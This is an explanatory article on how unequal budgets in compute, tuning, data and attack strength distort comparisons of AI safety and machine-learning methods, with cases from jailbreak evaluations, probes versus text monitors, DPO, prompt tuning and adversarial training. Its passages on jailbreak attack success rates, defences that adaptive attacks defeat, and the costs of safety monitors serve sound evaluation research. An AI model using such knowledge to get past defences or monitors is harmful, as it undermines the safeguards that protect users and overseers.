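# Unequal Budgets in Comparisons of AI Safety Methods

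## What is a budget in a comparison of methods, and what goes wrong when budgets differ?

AI safety research advances largely by comparing methods. A team proposes a new way to make a model resist misuse, follow human preferences or reveal its inner workings, runs it and an older method on the same test, and reports which scored better. The scores depend on both the methods and their budgets. A method's budget is the resources it was given, such as computing time, training examples or rounds of adjustment. When budgets differ, a reader cannot tell how much of a lead comes from the idea and how much from the extra resources.

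*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from research on probes. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them to detect, say, whether a sentence is grammatical. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and a probe can read those features instead. When SAE probes could use every word of a text and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes won far more often than they had before. They lost much of that gain after the researchers improved the ordinary probes to use every word too.

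### Methods, baselines and benchmarks

A method here is any procedure that others can repeat, such as a way to train a model, attack it, filter its output or read its activations. The baseline is the existing or simple method that the new one has to beat. Researchers usually compare the two on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The benchmark score is the resulting number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

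A measured attack success rate carries chance error even when everything else is equal. Commonly used safety datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give an example with 150 prompts and 75 successful attacks, where the 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 42 to 58 percent. A lead of a few percentage points on such a test may therefore be due to chance.

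A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Good values differ between methods, so teams try several and keep the best. Tuning effort is how many values they try and how carefully they do so.

A matched comparison holds one named budget the same for every method. Researchers need to name the budget because two methods with equal training data can still differ widely in compute.

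### Three fields where the problem arises

Robustness researchers study whether a model still behaves well when someone tries to make it fail. Against an image classifier, the attacker changes the pixels within a set limit, and the robust error is the share of images the model then gets wrong. Against a language model, the attacker rewrites a harmful request until the model complies, which is called a jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which this works.

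In learning from preferences, a person, or a strong model standing in for one, marks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those marks, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers have long used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for that last step. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the KL divergence measures how far its output distribution has moved. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to tune than RLHF with PPO, so the two methods differ in budget before an experiment starts.

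Dictionary learning is the attempt to break a model's activations into parts, called features, that a person can understand. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE with many features active at once reproduces the activations more accurately, but the result is harder to interpret. L0 is the average number of active features per input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Researchers use the features to build probes and to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by editing its activations while it runs.

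### Seven budgets that can differ

| Budget | What it counts | How a difference can favour a method |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Floating-point operations (FLOPs) or processor hours in training | Longer training often improves a model whatever the method |
| Compute at use | Text written or operations run per answer | Extra attempts raise accuracy by themselves |
| Tuning effort | Settings tried before the best result goes into the paper | The best of many tries looks better than the best of a few |
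| Sparsity | SAE features active per input (L0) | More active features give a more faithful copy |
| Attack strength | Size of the alteration, number of attempts, attacker's compute | A weak attack makes a defence look strong |
| Data and labels | Number and quality of examples | More or cleaner examples teach more |
| Helper model | Ability of the model that writes or judges training answers | A better teacher supplies better answers to imitate |

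Compute at use is easy to overlook because it is part of a method's design. In Self-Refine, a technique in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, three rounds take seven calls to the model, while a plain attempt takes one. Any improvement could come from the criticism or from the additional text. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, separated the two by spending the same number of generated tokens (word fragments) on repeated sampling, which asks the question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. In 36 comparisons on two mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no method reliably beat repeated sampling. In ten of them the method did reliably worse, and in all ten it was one in which the model inspects its own output. These models are small by current standards, so the ranking may not carry over to frontier systems, but comparisons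 on those systems still need to count the extra calls.

The choice of helper model can distort a comparison less visibly. Developers of open models used to train their models first on answers written by GPT-3.5, then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step brought large improvements, which were attributed to learning from AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write the training answers as well. Training on those answers alone then matched or beat the two-step procedure on every base model they tried. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of feedback came from switching to a better helper. They warn against extending this result to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

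Methods given the same budget setting may still run on different budgets. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes three automated machine-learning systems that were given the same "budget" parameter. Two used it as a hard time limit, while the third used it only as a guard on its main loop.

It is hard to say how often papers leave budgets unequal, but one audit outside safety offers some evidence. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review that compares specialised models with large general-purpose ones, coded the twelve comparisons on which its argument most depends. Only four controlled or reported compute, and four rested on unequal information or pretraining data. Twelve comparisons from one review are too few to establish how common the problem is. Within safety, Beyer and colleagues similarly complain that most attack papers report a single operating point, typically the one with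 the highest success rate achievable with the available resources.

### Why the winner can depend on the budget

Comparing methods at a single operating point is a problem because methods improve at different rates as their budgets grow. A trade-off curve plots a method's result at many budget levels, and two methods' curves can cross. The scores in this table are invented, and higher is better.

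| Budget | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60 | 40 |
| 10 units | 66 | 62 |
| 100 units | 69 | 80 |

Method A leads at budgets of 1 and 10 units, and method B leads at 100. Two careful teams with different resources could therefore each run a matched comparison and correctly name different winners for their own budgets.

A paper can report correct scores and still make a misleading comparison if it tests each method with a different budget. B with 10 units (62) beats A with 1 unit (60), although A leads when both have 1 unit and when both have 10. If a paper instead gives A 100 units and B 10, A wins by 69 to 62, although B would win by eleven points if it had 100 units too.

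A real crossing appears in work by Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, who compared DPO with flow steering. In flow steering, a small network pushes a model's activations away from those typical of unsafe answers and towards those typical of safe ones. Both methods learned from the same carefully filtered pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and the test was a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. These are the attack success rates on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, where lower is better:

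| Training pairs | DPO | Flow steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.339 | 0.318 |
| 200 | 0.335 | 0.274 |
| 500 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 2,000 | 0.128 | 0.269 |
| 5,406 | 0.003 | 0.256 |

A paper's recommendation would depend on how many pairs it used, because steering does better at 200 pairs but DPO does far better at the full 5,406. The crossing point is uncertain because the results from 500 pairs upwards are single runs, and the gap at 500 is about as large as the widest run-to-run spread that Guan and colleagues measured at the smaller sizes. A spread of that size is far too small to explain the reversal between the two ends of the table.

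Other budgets also shaped this result. DPO led at every size on the unfiltered preference data, so steering needed clean pairs to get ahead. The methods also used different amounts of compute on the same data, because each kept its own training recipe. DPO made two passes over the data and flow steering made ten, and larger datasets meant more training steps. A comparison at equal compute might put the crossing somewhere else.

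Attack strength can play the same role as data. The standard ranking of defences uses one fixed limit on how far an attacker may alter an image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied that limit. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under one measure of the alteration's size.

For attacks on language models, Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing methods on the other. If a paper fixes neither, its results often support no conclusion unless one method is better on every measure. Mirzaei goes further and treats the baseline, repeated sampling, as a curve of accuracy against budget, since it can run with two attempts or sixteen. A new method justifies its budget only if it is more accurate than repeated sampling at the same budget.

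### What equal budgets do to a reported gain

Once both methods receive the same budget, a reported gain may remain unchanged, shrink, vanish or turn into a loss, and each outcome calls for a different conclusion.

If the gain vanishes, the budget probably produced it. Sharma and colleagues found that further training on GPT-4's preferences brought no significant improvement once GPT-4 had written the training answers. But a small test can also hide a real gain. With 150 questions per benchmark, the standard errors in Mirzaei's comparisons range from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, so a true advantage of two points could easily go unnoticed.

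The advantage of SAE probes shrank against a better baseline because part of it came from access to every word of the text, which any probe can have. The remaining advantage may be a real benefit of the features, or it may disappear against an even better baseline. When a gain shrinks like this, what remains is an upper estimate until someone has tried hard to improve the competing method.

If two methods swap ranks when the budget is measured differently, the choice between them depends on which resource is scarce. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, the rules that update a model's weights in training. On small language models, Muon beat AdamW at equal data but lost to it at equal training time.

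### Why false gains matter more in safety

A firm that adopts a worse optimizer will probably notice, because its training runs cost more or produce weaker models. It may not notice a worse monitor, because the harmful outputs that the monitor misses look the same in the firm's logs as harmless ones. Defences are also harder to evaluate because attackers of a deployed model choose their own budget and have no reason to stop where the paper's attack stopped.

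*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-test by Nasr and colleagues (2025) of 12 defences whose original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, so the original evaluations had greatly overstated the protection.

Beyer and colleagues also set out the opposing view. Machine learning has progressed quickly despite flawed metrics, strong attacks are expensive to run, and small studies let academic groups test ideas they could not otherwise afford to. These are good reasons to use rough comparisons to find promising methods, but much weaker reasons for a developer to rely on them when deciding which safeguard to deploy.

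Unequal budgets can also make a useful safeguard look inferior. Guan and colleagues compared probes with text monitors, which are language models that read a conversation and flag harm. On AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful response above a random safe one, the best text monitor scored 0.996 and the best probe 0.982. But that text monitor needed roughly 760,000 times as much additional computation as another probe, which scored 0.971. The probe saves this much computation only when it reads activations that the model has already produced while writing its answer. For a developer who wants to screen every response, that saving may determine whether monitoring happens at all. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe to filter most of the traffic and a language model to judge the harder cases.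 The combination outperformed either tool alone at a range of compute budgets.

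## How large a gain can extra tuning produce by itself?

Papers usually report the best score each method reached but not how many settings the team tried, so readers can rarely tell how much tuning a method received. A team that tries twenty settings for its own method and one for the baseline will probably see its method win, even if the two are equally good. A short calculation gives the size of that advantage.

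### The expected best of n trials

Suppose a team draws settings at random and runs one trial with each. Let F(x) be the probability that a single trial scores x or less. The best of n independent trials is at most x only if all n of them are, which has probability F(x)^n. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the average best score from this, writing f for the probability density of one trial:

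E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)^(n−1) dx

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple depends only on n. The last column shows this result for a method with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Trials | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
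| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 |

Two identical methods, one tried 20 times and the other once, therefore differ by about 3.7 points on average. The first five trials add 2.3 points and the next 95 add only 2.7, so a team can remove much of the unfairness by giving the baseline even a few trials.

The gap also grows in proportion to the standard deviation of scores across settings. If that were only half a point, 20 trials would add 0.9 points. Methods that are sensitive to their settings gain the most from tuning, so they are at the greatest disadvantage when used as untuned baselines.

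If two equally good methods get m and n trials, each of the m + n trials is equally likely to be the best. The first method therefore has an m/(m + n) chance of a false win, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as ties are negligible. With 20 trials against one, that chance is about 95 percent.

The normal distribution is only an approximation. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, and some settings fail badly, so real scores often have a long lower tail and a short upper one. The best trial is then fewer standard deviations above the mean than the table indicates. Teams also rarely search at random. An engineer who adjusts the settings after each run may find good ones sooner, in which case the number of trials understates how effective the search was.

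### Computing the gain from a list of scores

A team that has run a random search can drop the normal assumption and use its own scores. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Validation data are the examples that a team uses to choose between settings, as distinct from the test data that it keeps for the final score. If the team has run B trials, the estimate for a search of n trials is:

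E[best of n] = sum over observed scores v of v × (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)

P(V ≤ v) is the share of the B scores that are at or below v, and P(V < v) is the share strictly below it. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of n draws is v. The calculation needs no further training runs.

For example, if five trials score 62, 68, 70, 71 and 74, and n = 2, then 74 gets a weight of 1² − 0.8² = 0.36, because all five scores are at or below 74 and four fifths are below it. The weights for the other scores, from 71 down to 62, are 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The weighted sum is 71.2, compared with a plain average of 69.

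Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) show in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this formula's estimate is too low on average for any search longer than one trial, because the formula lets the same trial be drawn twice. They instead take the best score from every possible group of n different trials and average those scores.

| Trials in the search | Original formula | Tang and colleagues' formula |
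|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| 3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 74.0 |

The correction can change which network ranks first. In simulations based on real text-classification results, Tang and colleagues found a case with 25 observed trials where the original formula ranked the wrong network first for searches of 20 trials or more. Their own formula is still unreliable at that end of the curve, and for n = 5 in the example it just returns the single best score. They also found that 95 percent confidence intervals computed by resampling the observed scores, a common method, contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time for searches of 20 trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later derived confidence bands that keep their stated reliability with small samples and any distribution of scores.

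These curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for searches of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better after that. In another experiment, they measured the budget in hours and compared three ways of feeding word representations to a classifier. The method that needed the least computation did best below two hours, the middle one did best between roughly six hours and a day, and the one that needed the most did best at around ten days.

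### Better settings and lucky noise

A long search can raise a score in two ways. It may find a setting that really is better, in which case the score is accurate but the comparison is unfair, because nobody looked for a better setting for the baseline. It may also pick a run that scored well by luck, either because of its random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) or because it happened to get some of the test questions right. The gain from luck disappears when the team repeats the run with new seeds and new questions.

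If setting quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the winner's lead equals the share of the variance that comes from the settings. In the example with a total standard deviation of 2, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1.6 and noise has one of 1.2. The variances are then 2.56 and 1.44, so settings account for 64 percent of the total. Of the 3.7 points that 20 trials add, about 2.4 are real and 1.3 are luck. The team would report 73.7 and get about 72.4 on fresh data.

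A team can estimate the noise by running one setting several times with different seeds and comparing the spread of those scores with the spread across settings. It can measure more directly how much of its own result was luck by rerunning the winning setting with new seeds, on questions not used in the search, and seeing how far the score drops. To find out how much of the remaining lead comes from tuning, the team has to search the baseline's settings equally thoroughly and test the best one on fresh data too.

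Testing on fresh data does not by itself make the comparison fair. In the example, the tuned method's score of 72.4 is accurate, but it is still 2.4 points higher than the score of an identical method that was run once.

No correction for luck is perfect. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that when every option has only a noisy score, there is no unbiased estimator of the best option's true value. Taking the highest average overstates that value. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly selects an option on one part of the data and scores it on another, but its accuracy depends heavily on the problem.

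### Image generators under equal tuning

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared competing methods after giving each the same hyperparameter search. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants but did not agree on which was best.

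Lucic and colleagues compared seven variants on four image collections. They used the same network architecture throughout, with a close equivalent for the one variant that needed a different design. Each variant got 100 random settings per collection, and the best setting then ran 50 more times with different seeds. Those reruns matter because they remove most of the luck of a single good seed. The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. These are the averages for the original "non-saturating" GAN and three of its successors:

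| Variant | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beat the original. They also found that a weaker variant with a large search could beat a stronger one with a small search.

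With equal tuning, no variant was best on every dataset, but some differences on particular datasets were too large to be noise. WGAN had a better average score than the original GAN on all four datasets, although by only 0.1 points on digits. On faces, WGAN GP beat the original by 25 points, while scores varied by only about 1 to 3 points between seeds.

The fixed architecture also limits the result, and Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and harder images might reveal bigger differences. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, extended the work to other parts of the training recipe. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark of whole families of architectures, found lasting differences. StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN and was harder to train on collections whose classes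 differ widely.

### Reinforcement learning and the choice of seed

In reinforcement learning, noise alone can look like a difference between methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), to train a simulated robot to run. They did this ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the reward in each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

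The published figure shows one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment proves that such a gap can arise by chance but not how often it does. Such gaps were still a serious problem for the field because every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out. Some teams also ran several trials and reported only the best few, which adds the best-of-n effect to already large noise.

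Henderson and colleagues also found that settings affected the performance of PPO, the algorithm that later became standard in RLHF. On a hopping task, PPO earned an average reward of 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one, with nothing else changed. They suspected that the larger network needed a different learning rate or limit on update size. Anyone who uses PPO as a baseline for a newer preference method can easily make PPO look worse than it is.

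Even the choice of software changed the result. With the same settings, three published implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A new method that scored 1,000 would beat two of these baselines and lose to the third.

Later work treated choosing seeds as part of the search. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes choosing and reporting seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem, in which a team that looks at many results will find some good ones by chance. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a robot simulator that removes one source of randomness by behaving identically every time. Five PPO runs with the same seed on a hovering task produced matching learning curves, but the curves from five runs with different seeds still varied widely.

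### The winner's curse in language model benchmarks

Developers now tune prompts as well as training runs. An automated tuner writes many candidate prompts, tests them on benchmark questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If developers then report that score, the figure includes any luck that raised it above the others, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated choosing among candidate prompts that all had the same true accuracy, about 60 percent, using a 500-question test. One system always chose from 3 candidates, and the other chose from between 3 and 50. With 50 candidates, the best score overstated true accuracy by 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 points with 3. The system with 50 candidates scored higher 94 percent of the time, which matches the m/(m + n) rule's prediction of 50/53.

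They then tested real models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to see whether the tuned system beat the model's default prompt. Eleven open-weight models, two tuners, two subjects and four tuning budgets gave 176 combinations. In each, the tuner used 100 questions to produce a shortlist of 6 or 10 prompts, and more than 1,000 other questions were available for evaluation.

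Researchers usually report such a result by scoring the whole shortlist on the evaluation questions and publishing the highest score. By the study's main measure, this gave the wrong answer to the tuned-versus-default question in 67 of 176 combinations (38 percent), counting exact ties as wrong. A correction that Zhang and colleagues call SIREN was wrong in 9.

SIREN works in four steps:

1. Freeze the shortlist once the tuner has finished.
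2. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves, and use one half to give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Score the weighted shortlist on the other half, so that no question both sets the weights and measures the result in the same split.
4. Repeat the split ten times, average the results and compute a confidence interval that allows for chance in the weighting as well as in the scoring.

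The 38 percent disagreement is measured against the performance of SIREN's own weighted shortlist, in which the weights are nearly equal. Two prompts with accuracies of 20 and 30 percent, for example, get weights in a ratio of only about 1 to 1.1. The comparison therefore assumes a developer who picks a prompt from the shortlist almost at random, whereas most developers would deploy the best one. Much of the disagreement comes from that difference, so the 38 percent is not the rate at which luck misleads developers.

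Zhang and colleagues checked this by judging each way of reporting against the result that its own selection rule should achieve on newly drawn questions:

| Way of reporting | Correct by the common yardstick | Correct by its own target | Average error against its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the shortlist | 109 of 176 | 165 of 176 | 0.22 points |
| SIREN | 167 of 176 | 165 of 176 | 0.24 points |

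On this fairer test the two were equally reliable. Luck could have little effect because the shortlists were short and the evaluation sets were large. The check may still understate that effect, because the "new" questions were random redraws from the original ones and the calculation treated each prompt's observed accuracy as its true accuracy, so any luck in the original set remained. Splitting the questions once, choosing the best prompt on one part and scoring it on the other, did worse, with 126 correct answers out of 176. Holding back data removes a bias but leaves fewer questions for both choosing and scoring, and with so few candidates that loss can outweigh the benefit.

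SIREN's confidence intervals also apply only to the shortlist from one finished search, and a second search might produce a different shortlist. Full nested cross-validation accounts for this by repeating the whole search within each split of the data, which took 20 complete tuning runs for a single model, subject and budget in the study. Neither procedure gives every method in a comparison an equal search, so a baseline that ran on its default prompt would still need tuning.

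## Did newer ways of training robust image classifiers beat the original method?

A baseline can lose a comparison simply because a team trained it for too long. This happened in research on adversarial training, the main way to make image classifiers resist altered inputs. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published a method called TRADES, which seemed far better than the original method that Madry and colleagues had introduced in 2017. Much of the apparent lead came from differences in when each team stopped training.

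### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training repeats an inner search and an outer step. The inner search looks for a small alteration to each training image that makes the model as wrong as possible. The outer step then adjusts the model's weights so that it does better on the altered images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal as:

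min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its correct label and δ for a change from the permitted set Δ. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is a change of at most 8 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Finding the true maximum is too expensive for a large network. The original method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

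1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. Calculate how a change in each colour value would affect the loss.
3. Move every value a small step, typically 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from where it started.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times in all, then update the weights on the altered image.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step search makes each training step use about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

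TRADES changes what the model learns from the altered image:

min over θ of the average of [ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + β × max over δ in Δ of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ)) ]

The loss now applies to the original image, and the KL term penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered images. The inner search therefore looks for the alteration that changes the output most, whether or not it makes the answer wrong. The constant β sets the weight of the KL term. *SORA* (2026), a paper on cheaper adversarial training, gives 6 as the recommended value for CIFAR-10.

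Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The original method's loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The TRADES loss is −ln 0.9 + 6 × 0.226, or 1.46, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the disagreement between the two outputs.

### What stopping early did to the comparison

Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse with long training, so teams usually train them for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that long adversarial training can make a classifier less robust. They ran the original method on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Robust error on the test images fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4 percent by the end, even though the model kept improving on its training images.

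They call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust error rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent when they continued training a published model. When they lowered the learning rate gradually instead of suddenly, the error still rose late in training, and its lowest point was higher.

Zhang and colleagues had largely avoided the problem. Their code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped one epoch later, as Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Madry and colleagues had trained for 200 epochs without stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, TRADES overfitted too:

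| Method | Robust error at the best checkpoint | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, run again by Rice and colleagues | 44.1% | 50.6% |

TRADES and the original method score within a point of each other if both stop at their best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), and also if both run to the end. A gap of 7 points appears only when TRADES stops early and the original does not.

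The paper's headline comparison is between an error of 43.2 percent for the original method, stopped early, and the 43.4 percent that Zhang and colleagues had published for TRADES, but the two figures come from slightly different attacks. With the attack from the TRADES paper, the original method's error was 42.3 percent, against 43.4 for TRADES. With Rice and colleagues' own, somewhat stronger attack, it was 43.2 percent against 45.0. The original method was therefore ahead by 1.1 or 1.8 points, depending on the attack, rather than the 0.2 points in the headline comparison.

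Choosing when to stop training is part of a method's tuning budget because each checkpoint is a candidate model. A team that saves 200 checkpoints from one training run and reports the best has chosen among 200 models. This takes no extra training, but it does require labelled images and an attack on every checkpoint the team considers.

Nearly all the benefit of stopping early was a real improvement in the model rather than luck in choosing the best of many checkpoints. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network, which had a robust error of 46.9 percent on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself gave 46.7 percent. A fair comparison still has to let both methods stop early.

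Rice and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and two ways of distorting or blending training images. When trained to the end, none of these did as well as early stopping, and combining them with early stopping lowered the error by at most another 0.4 points. Extra data helped more, with robust error falling to 40.2 percent when they combined early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

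"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training. Its comparison with TRADES used the same attack and each method's best checkpoint, but the two methods had different weight decay settings, which left a gap in the evidence.

### How a common weight decay put TRADES back ahead

Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training images. Rice and colleagues had set weight decay to 0.0005, while Zhang and colleagues had used 0.0002 for TRADES.

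Pang and colleagues found such differences throughout the field when they listed the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and only TRADES and the version of the original method by Rice and colleagues stopped it early.

To see how much this mattered, Pang and colleagues changed one setting of the original method at a time. The table gives robust accuracy, which is 100 percent minus robust error, for a large network under a ten-step PGD attack. Their default setup scored 56.6 percent.

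| Change from the default | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | 49.5% |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 50.2% |
| Batches of 512 images, with a proportionally higher learning rate | 55.5% |
| Adam optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 52.5% |
| Mild label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) | 57.3% |
| Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 epochs | 56.3% |

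Changing weight decay alone shifted robust accuracy by 7 points, several times the differences Rice and colleagues had measured between methods. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, from 85.9 percent at the lowest weight decay to 86.1 percent at the highest, so a team that used it to choose weight decay would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Pang and colleagues then trained TRADES with both values of weight decay. These are the robust accuracies of the same large network under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

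| Weight decay | Original | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES scores higher in both rows, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. But if each method keeps the weight decay its own team used, the original method scores higher, at 52.2 percent to 50.9. The difference in weight decay probably explains much of why the original looked slightly better in Rice and colleagues' comparison.

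The advantage of TRADES is unlikely to be noise, since five training runs with different seeds varied by only about 0.1 points. TRADES also did not benefit from more careful tuning, because the better weight decay came from a recipe for the original method. But at the higher weight decay, TRADES classified only 84.0 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.1 percent for the original method. On a smaller network, TRADES led in robust accuracy by only about half a point.

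TRADES therefore gains a little robustness and loses a little ordinary accuracy. Developers can adjust this tradeoff by changing β, so a full comparison would plot robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy for both methods at many settings.

The more recent *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also found that TRADES did better overall. It compared the two objectives on 40 networks already trained on large image collections, using six small datasets and several kinds of alteration. The researchers tuned each combination of network and objective separately. The advantage of TRADES grew with the size of the network. The paper lists the three best combinations each for small, medium and large networks, and eight of those nine used TRADES. The two objectives were about equal on networks built on attention, the mechanism behind language models. The tuning was not perfectly equal, because the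 researchers fixed the total compute rather than the number of trials, so networks that needed less compute to train could have more trials.

Training settings have also become more uniform. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), which proposes a new training method, uses the same weight decay and 110-epoch schedule as Pang and colleagues' default. For its comparison with the leading methods, it switches to the 200 epochs that those methods use.

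### Older baselines in certified training

All these results depend on how strong the attack is. Certified training avoids that problem by aiming for a proof that the model is robust. A program called a verifier checks whether any permitted alteration to an image could change the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the answer stays correct.

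The standard baseline is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each input value with a range and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. If two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, for example, their sum lies between −2 and 2. These ranges become too wide in deep networks, so newer methods use them less. SABR calculates ranges for only a small region around an input altered to cause an error, TAPS uses ranges for only the first part of the network, and MTL-IBP combines the IBP loss with the loss under an ordinary attack.

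Papers on the newer methods often copied the baselines' scores from earlier papers, even though the verifiers and the time allowed for verification differed. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the old and new methods with the same network architecture and verifier. They tuned the settings for each method and corrected errors in how earlier code handled normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network. In the table, each arrow runs from the published certified accuracy to the new one. "Best newer method" means the highest score among SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and STAPS, which combines SABR and TAPS.

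| Dataset and limit on the alteration | IBP | Best newer method | Lead of the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 97.95 → 98.26 | 98.39 → 98.52 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 0.52 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
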